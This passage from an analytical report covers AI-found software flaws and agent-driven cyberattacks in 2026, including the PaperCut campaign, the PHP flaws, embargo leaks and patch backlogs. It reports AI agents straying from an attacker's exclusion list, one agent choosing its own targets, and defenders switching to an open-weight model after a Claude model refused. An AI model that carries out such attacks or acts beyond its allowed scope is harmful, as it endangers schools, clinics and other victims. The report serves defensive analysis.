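Mosk calls the decline suggestive, not established, because only thirteen firms had access. The decline's statistical clarity also depends on the comparison group. It is clear only after one month, not three, against Chinese firms, and only after three months, not one, against the 26 large firms. Attacks on Chinese products, many of them home routers, come to light slowly, with the first evidence appearing a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the firms with access. Only eight Chinese flaws in the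 main window had known attacks within three months, so that comparison rests on very little data.

Attackers can learn from every patch where a flaw was, so hundreds of extra patches a month might have led to many more attacks on unpatched machines. Mosk found that the number of attacks held steady, although the amount of published exploit code grew about as fast as disclosures. The count rules out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction, and it includes no flaws published after May. Google's count of exploitation across all software did rise in 2026.

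There is also no evidence yet that defenders deprived attackers of usable flaws. The number of zero-days in these firms' products stayed at about four a month, when it should have fallen if defenders had succeeded. A fall might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before the launch. RAND's study of a private collection of such exploits suggests that they can last for years.

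Mosk also has no data on whether users installed the patches, and a fix that reached a Linux distribution in a day may still have taken a month to reach a clinic's computers.

### The surge in numbers

The increase soon spread well beyond the first partners. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations. It found about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July, while the highest monthly count before the launch was about 490. Epoch AI thinks part of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from about 28 CVEs a month before the launch to more than 700 from June to September.

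For version 150 of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in an earlier version. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, about twenty times its monthly average for 2025.

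Mozilla could do this because it already had most of what the work required. Pesoli and colleagues point out that its engineers built the model into their existing fuzzing system, which ran the tests, removed duplicates and passed the rest to staff who checked patches and prepared releases. According to pancake, more than 100 developers took part. Mozilla also found in its logs that the model had repeatedly tried one kind of escape that an earlier change to Firefox's design had blocked, so the older work on general barriers was still useful.

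### Repair as the bottleneck

Most open-source projects have far fewer staff than Mozilla. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of them, and by its May report the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found 90.6% to be real. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

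Seventy-five is low partly because the usual 90 days had not yet passed. But the backlog kept growing. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the figures for flaws of every severity, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
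| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have lacked a known patch more than five months later. The true unpatched share is probably somewhat lower, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that many of the reported findings were duplicates.

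Companies repairing their own code were much faster than open-source maintainers. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is largely because a company can assign staff to its own code, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

The delay matters because an attacker who later gets a similar model can find the same unrepaired flaw and use it.

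### What a fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues set out the costs in a simple model:

*C*(total) = *C*(search) + *C*(checking) + *C*(proving impact) + *C*(preparing a fix) + *C*(review and release).

The cost of a fix is the total cost of search, checking and repair divided by the number of reports that maintainers accept as real vulnerabilities, not by the number of all reports. Public accounts often give only the search cost. Anthropic, for instance, spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs that searched the operating system OpenBSD and found several dozen flaws. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the search cost at most $417 to $833 per flaw, excluding checking and repair.

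The first Firefox search, with its 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities, gives a fuller example. Suppose the search cost $10,000 and each report took an hour to check at $150 an hour, both within the ranges that Pesoli and colleagues consider. Suppose also that each real flaw took eight hours to repair, review and release. The eight-hour figure is invented, and the example leaves out the cost of proving impact.

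| | Search | Checking | Repair and release | Cost per fix | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $10,000 | $16,800 | $26,400 | $2,418 | 288 |
| Search ten times cheaper | $1,000 | $16,800 | $26,400 | $2,009 | 288 |
| Nine in ten reports are real | $10,000 | $3,600 | $26,400 | $1,818 | 200 |
| The same, and repairs take half as long | $10,000 | $3,600 | $13,200 | $1,218 | 112 |

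Making the search ten times cheaper lowers the cost of a fix by only 17% and saves the maintainers no time. If the image library's volunteers could spare ten hours a week between them, they would need 29 weeks for the first two cases and 11 for the last. Pesoli and colleagues would therefore judge such projects by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. They also argue that companies that depend on open-source software should pay for checking and draft repairs before they send a report.

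### False reports and good ones

A false report takes up a maintainer's time without improving the software. Historically, about 15% of the reports sent to curl's bug bounty were valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5% as people submitted reports that language models had made up, according to Happe and colleagues. The maintainers had to read about twenty reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven, and the number of reports was at a record high. They stopped paying bounties in early 2026. Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, reports that several other bounty programmes closed or banned AI-written reports.

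The reports to curl then got better, but reviewing them became a new problem for its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who was soon "spending multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports".

The maintainer of radare2, who signs himself pancake, faced an extreme case of this. He looks after more than a million lines of code, mostly alone and as a hobby, and his project's rules call for fixing any known vulnerability within 24 hours. One night in October, Anthropic's scanning service sent him 372 reports at once. He got his employer to free up a couple of weeks and fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days, with the help of several language models.

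His experience largely supports the view that better reports reduce the work. Each came with an input that reproduced the flaw, so he could test them all, and he spotted no false alarms. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla also valued short test cases, detailed proofs and draft patches. The draft patches helped pancake less because they often treated a symptom, overlooked a design decision or left similar bugs in nearby code. Investigating one report could reveal four more bugs, and his list grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. Proofs can remove most of the work of checking, as in the third row of the table, but it is less clear that draft patches can halve the work of repair.

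He also had advantages that many volunteers lack, namely a sympathetic employer and a good command of the newest tools.

### Those without access

The programme made some software safer than other software. The Chinese firms removed about half as many hidden flaws as the firms with access to the model. Mosk compares the restriction on access to an export control set by a private company. The restriction also affects people outside China, because attackers build networks of hijacked Chinese-made routers and can use them against anyone.

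Narrow access also makes a programme hard to judge from outside. Pesoli and colleagues note that if only a few organisations can run a model, nobody else can measure how many of its reports are wrong or how much work it leaves for maintainers. They prefer schemes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives defenders less restricted models after checking their identity. OpenAI planned to extend it to thousands of people. In October, Anthropic took a similar approach, with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

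Restrictions can also block defenders during an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with a Claude model, which refused because of its safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Happe and colleagues, they instead used an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Defenders can also lose access to a model entirely. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) mentions a US government directive that forced Anthropic to disable a later model, Fable 5, worldwide.

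The restriction may not have given defenders much of a lead. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes a team at Arizona State University that used older OpenAI models to search the Linux kernel, where Mythos Preview had reportedly found 479 vulnerabilities. The team found about 300 at first, about 600 after organising the models' work in a similar way, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known flaws. The vulnerabilities in these totals may not be comparable in severity. Even so, the team did not need the restricted model to find flaws faster than it could report them, and a capable attacker might not need it either.

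### Whether the surge will run dry

In the WeLiveSecurity article, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET suggests that discoveries may peak and then decline, because the stock of old software is large but finite and developers can use the same models to check new code before release. He concedes that this may be "misplaced optimism". Anthropic hopes for a similar outcome, a permanent advantage for defenders, but warns of a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain in the short term, because defenders already struggle to keep up with patching, but think AI defences may restore the balance later.

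So far, software has run out of only the flaws that a particular tool can find. In both radare2 and Firefox, a newer system found many more after an earlier one had searched. Each stronger model may find further flaws, and whoever gets the model first will have the advantage until they are fixed.

Growth in the number of published flaws may have begun to slow. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts CVEs from all organisations, with 5,923 in March and 17,223 in November. The monthly total grew by 22% in September and 14% in October, but by only 1% in November. One month is weak evidence, and the slowdown may reflect how many people are available to check and publish flaws rather than how many flaws remain. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger when the ledger listed 421 patched findings, and noted that Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of its findings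 to maintainers. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic told them.

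## Attacks made with language-model agents in 2026

Most of the evidence about language models so far has come from defenders, who publish the flaws they find. In 2026, investigators also caught attackers using the models, and in a few cases recorded enough detail to show what the models contributed.

### The zero-day of May

On 11 May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to help develop a zero-day exploit for a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The exploit let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the group meant to use it in a mass attack.

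Google had high confidence, based mainly on the exploit's code, that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code included a severity score that the model had apparently made up, detailed help menus, and tutorial-style comments explaining each part. A criminal writing a tool for his own group has little reason to include these. Google said the model was not its own Gemini.

These signs are stronger evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model for the exploit. The flaw is consistent with Google's account. It was a logic error in which the code relied on a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Language models are much better than fuzzers at noticing such errors, but people who read code closely notice them too.

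Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company had identified an attacker with a zero-day "that we believe was developed with AI". SiliconANGLE called this the first confirmed case, which is a stronger claim than Google's.

Two things may explain why the mass attack seems not to have happened. The criminals made implementation mistakes that probably interfered with it, and Google found the exploit and told the tool's maker, who released a patch. Google claims only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. The attackers still found the flaw first, so they were ahead on that measure, though they apparently did little harm with it.

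John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, thinks that for each zero-day investigators can trace to AI, there are probably many more that they can't. This is plausible, because a careful group would delete the comments, but it is a guess about cases that nobody has seen.

### PaperCut

PaperCut sells software that schools and other organisations use to track and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 it published an advisory about two flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. GreyNoise, a company that uses decoy machines to observe attackers, had been watching one internet address since early July because someone was using it to attack other products. Four days after the advisory, the address's operator, probably a Russian speaker, began targeting PaperCut.

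The operator set up a workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August and downloaded the advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch. By 15:54 the AI was comparing the two versions and developing exploits, a job that Brumley's group had partly automated for simple cases in 2008. The first break-in at a real organisation, in Australia, came at 18:39, just under four hours after the start. By 21:00 the operator controlled that organisation's whole network.

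The main campaign began at 08:30 the next morning with hundreds of agents. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, when GreyNoise recorded the last break-in, the campaign had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Of these installations, 204 were in education, nine in government and eight in healthcare or social care.

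| How far the attack got | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Into the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected passwords or other credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Collected deeper secrets of the machine or network | 147 | 33% |
| Controlled the whole network | 12 | 3% |

The last row matters most for harm, because a print server is seldom worth much by itself. The attack reached full control in only twelve cases, partly because the operator left many victims alone for days after breaking in. In those twelve, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. Ordinary protections also worked in some cases, and a web filter run by Cloudflare, an internet services company, stopped at least one attempt. GreyNoise and several incident-response firms warned victims around the clock. GreyNoise could not tell whether the operator meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to someone else.

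The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's program for directing coding agents, but used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. GreyNoise does not give the model's exact name. DeepSeek lets anyone download its main models and charges little to use them, so the attacker needed neither a restricted model nor much money. The safeguards that American companies put on their models made no difference here. But the task was easier than finding a zero-day, because a published patch showed where the flaws were.

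A human operator stayed in charge throughout, and the software paused at 16:04 to request permission to continue. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files that the operator had left exposed online, including the agents' notes on finished work, obstacles, ideas to try next and interruptions by the user. Two security firms reached much the same account from different evidence, making this the best documented of the year's attacks.

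The operator had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise counted 20 of the 440 victims in eight of those countries. GreyNoise attributes this to agents straying from their instructions. A few of these victims may instead come from earlier that afternoon, when the operator tested exploits on servers in Africa before the target list excluded any countries.

Four days from disclosure to attack is not especially fast by the standard of Rapid7's 2022 figures, and in 2003 worms running a fixed program were already breaking into hundreds of servers in minutes. But attackers usually needed skilled people to write the exploit, correct it when it failed and find a way through each victim's network. If one person needed two hours for each of 395 networks, the work would take 790 hours, or about twenty weeks full-time, whereas hundreds of agents could do it within a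 day.

Any school that installed the patch within four days was safe from this campaign, but the clinic would have been vulnerable throughout.

In another campaign, an agent worked with less supervision. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a recovered log which shows that, after a single human prompt, the agent compared products by how many copies were online and chose its own targets. Ordinary careful configuration of the target machines stopped the agent.

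### Two flaws in PHP

Defenders had early success with the two PHP flaws that leaked in October. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif, a security research firm, used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw as part of an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects. Wiz, a cloud security company, found both flaws independently. OpenAI then spent two months coordinating maintainers, researchers and security companies so that patches and protective filters would be ready before anyone else knew of the flaws. PHP runs perhaps 70% of websites, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026).

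| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The PHP Foundation learns of one flaw, but a fix stalls |
| August 2026 | Calif finds a flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 16 October | The software supplier Chainguard hears that something is coming, and finds the same flaw that night |
| 17 October | Someone tries an exploit on one of Amazon's decoy machines |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Exploit code appears, and several attackers try it |
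| 21 October, before 08:00 | Chainguard ships its fixed versions early |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | The PHP project releases the patches |
| 24 October | A decoy server records the first confirmed break-in |

Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the PHP Foundation, which funds much of the language's development, found one of the flaws in 2024 but stalled for months on the repair. If it had finished the repair then, the flaw would not have been there to attack in 2026. The Foundation now wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work.

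*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes at length a post about the first attempt by CJ Moses of Amazon. Moses wrote that the attempt came from a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, which Amazon took to suggest a real attacker rather than a researcher. Amazon did not know how the attacker had got the exploit, or whether it would have worked on an ordinary server. Moses did not mention AI in the post. The attacker may have received a leak or found the flaw separately, with or without a model.

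Chainguard supplies companies with ready-built copies of open-source software. Its head, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release of the fix by saying that people were already reporting attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up and that Lorenc made the wrong choice. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the PHP Foundation also blamed Chainguard. However, the embargo was already failing. Poireault dates the leak to the day before, and Amazon saw exploit code twelve hours before the official patches. The early release protected Chainguard's customers, but it also gave attackers a finished fix they could study to target everyone else.

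Few attacks succeeded at first. On 23 October dozens of experts said they knew of no successful attempt (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Much of the published exploit code worked only in a laboratory, and one of the main obstacles was address space layout randomisation, the protection that had also defeated AEG and Mayhem. The security company VulnCheck developed a way past it, which it called far from trivial, so the protection delayed attacks but did not make unpatched servers safe. The delay was needed because, a day after the release, about 41 million PHP services on the internet were still running affected versions and about 1 million had a fixed one.

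GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts on its decoys by 28 October and two confirmed successes, both from the same address. Only some of the decoys were vulnerable and many attackers used code that could not work, so these figures do not give a success rate for real servers. More serious attacks followed. The security firm Dream, quoted by Tsai, found traces of what looked like an AI-assisted Chinese campaign that combined the PHP flaws with a second exploit and had compromised 25 servers, some of them in a network affiliated with the US government. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) appears to describe the same campaign, but counts 24 firewalls and targets in four countries.

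The threat of attack also disrupted sites that had not been attacked. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sites that closed or stopped accepting posts while they waited for the patch, including the message board 4chan and several hobby sites. The Internet Archive, a free digital library, however, went offline briefly after it saw attacks. Its staff used a Claude model to write fixes for old versions of PHP that they still ran, used other models to simulate attacks on the result, and had the site back within a day.

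### When a rumour is enough

Chainguard rediscovered the PHP flaw using a frontier model. Lorenc says that on the Friday his team knew only that something was coming in PHP. They gave the model little more than a request to look for serious flaws in the language, and it had found this one by that night.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, had described a similar experience that August. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's finding that his own agents could locate a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have exploited it well before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison commented that this seems incompatible with the way open-source projects use embargoes.

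A hint helps an attacker because it narrows the search. Suppose a phone depends on 1,000 components, including the image library, and an agent takes an hour to examine each. Searching them all would take 1,000 hours and might find nothing. If the attacker hears a rumour that someone is rushing to fix the part that reads pictures, the list might shrink to ten, and the attacker also learns that there is something to find.

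By this reasoning, defenders can help attackers find a flaw even without revealing any technical details. Before the October release, the PHP Foundation announced the hour of the patch and said it would fix two critical flaws. Administrators needed that notice to have staff ready, but an attacker with a good model could also use it.

The length of an embargo also matters more. If attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding a flaw themselves, an eight-week embargo fails about 8% of the time. If better models raise that chance to 10% a week, it fails about 57% of the time, while a one-week embargo fails 10% of the time. Telling more companies adds to the risk. If each of twenty companies has a 2% chance of leaking, at least one leaks about a third of the time. But if coordinators leave a company out, its customers have no protection on the day of release.

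Madhavapeddy recommends patching and releasing faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) of the software company Red Hat replies that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. The PHP case partly supports both views. Two months of quiet coordination put patches and filters in place before any known large attack, but several groups found the same flaws in that time. A one-week embargo might have ended before the attempt of 17 October, though it might also have produced a worse patch. The Linux kernel's developers already treat bugs that people find with AI as public from the start.

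Two reports of this kind provide little evidence about ordinary attackers. Madhavapeddy and Chainguard's engineers are experts, and neither has published how often their agents followed a rumour and found nothing.

### A simulated company network

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest simulated company network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found the PHP flaw, never took over the network. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, so both Astra models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

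Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. In a real company, staff or monitoring software may notice an intruder, and a single alert can end an attack, but it is unknown how often that would have happened here.

Even so, the institute tested the step where the PaperCut campaign was weakest, moving from a first foothold to full control of a network. The campaign's agents got into 395 organisations but took control of only 12 networks. The institute had earlier estimated that the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, attackers could have a freely downloadable model with similar abilities during 2027.

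### Arguments over who gains

Yujin Potter, Wenbo Guo, Dawn Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that advanced AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, mainly because attackers can tolerate a much higher failure rate. The PaperCut agents took control of about 3% of the organisations they entered, which was enough to make the effort worthwhile. A patching tool that worked 3% of the time would be useless, and even the best systems in DARPA's second contest were well short of reliable.

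Defenders can reply that failed attacks also carry risks for attackers. GreyNoise was watching the PaperCut operator because of his earlier attacks on other products, and each conspicuous attempt gives defenders another chance to detect an attacker. A company that searches its own program before release doesn't face this risk. It can run a mediocre agent a thousand times and keep the few good results before attackers have a copy. This argument is strong for new software from a well-run company, but much weaker for software that has been on the clinic's computers for years.

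Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that attackers used to concentrate on software with millions of users because finding a flaw took so much skilled work. If models make the search cheap, they argued, attackers can look for easy flaws in thousands of products with a few thousand users each, and can tailor their demands to what they find on each victim's machine. The makers of such products can use the same search, but small makers often have nobody to repair the flaws it finds, as the backlog of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects suggests.

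*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, focuses on what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Many have escaped attack because they were not worth an attacker's time. If attacking 400 small organisations one by one costs $200,000 in skilled labour, the attacker has to make more than $500 from each to profit. If agents reduce the cost to $4,000, that threshold falls to $10.

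This changes the earlier conclusion that faster exploits mainly hurt people who patch promptly, because exposed organisations are not always attacked. If attackers working by hand could reach only 20 of 400 vulnerable organisations before the rest installed the patch, the clinic had a 5% chance of being among them. If agents can reach all 400 in two days, the clinic will almost certainly be attacked. Murphy and Stone add that such organisations will need to do better than match today's best defenders, because attackers will also have exploits sooner. The PaperCut campaign, which involved many schools, looks much like what they predicted, although GreyNoise thinks the number of schools mostly reflects who buys the product.

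The best reply is that slow organisations can leave their defence to others. PaperCut also sells a version that it hosts and updates itself, and the campaign exploited only the version that customers run on their own servers. An outside filter stopped an attack on at least one of those servers. Moving a school's printing to a hosted service is fairly easy, but the clinic's X-ray viewer may have no hosted version. If it does, moving to it would make the clinic depend on a single supplier whose failure could affect every customer at once.

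Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks there is no single answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In a 2025 analysis he collected nine existing arguments that cyber conflict favours offence, nine that it favours defence, and 48 claims about its general character, and asked how AI would affect each. He found 44 likely effects, some of which help attackers and some defenders. The analysis is a useful check on arguments that rely on one mechanism, but it does not show which effects are largest. For example, if organisations take months to install patches, that delay could outweigh a dozen improvements elsewhere. Lohn also wrote before agents could do what they did in 2026.

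The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February before Mythos Preview and any of these attacks, likewise calls the balance uncertain. PaperCut could support the view that attackers have since pulled ahead. The PHP flaws could count against it, because they had survived for years until defenders used models to find them and got them repaired. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain first and defenders later, which is compatible with both cases and with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of growing investment on both sides.

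A comparison of attackers and defenders should include the work and disruption of patching, even where no attack succeeds. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of vulnerabilities published that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches for flaws that Mythos had found. In the same month, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and others, and press reports suggested that hurried patching was to blame. If so, patching caused some organisations roughly the harm they feared from attackers.

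### What three incidents leave open

The May zero-day, the PaperCut campaign and the PHP attacks cannot show whether attacks became more common in 2026. They are known because the attackers were careless or unlucky. Google recognised the zero-day by its tutorial-style comments, and the PaperCut operator left his files exposed. Three known cases imply about six in total if half of all attacks with language models leave such traces, but about 150 if only one in fifty does. A rise in reported cases could also mean only that investigators have learned what to look for.

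The incidents also do not show what would have happened without the models. Attackers had already used earlier PaperCut flaws to break into servers and extort the victims, so someone might have exploited the August flaws by hand, though probably against fewer organisations. In the PHP case, the role of AI is mostly unknown on the attackers' side, although it is clear on the defenders' side.

Existing statistics are badly suited to measuring how agents have changed attacks. The PaperCut campaign adds two entries to a count of exploited vulnerabilities, and it would have added the same two if the operator had attacked one school instead of several hundred. The time to exploit would be four days in either case. Researchers would need to know how many organisations attackers harm through each flaw and how many people carry out the attacks. Investigators could estimate both from random samples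 of break-ins from before and after agents became common, including routine ones that no security company writes up.
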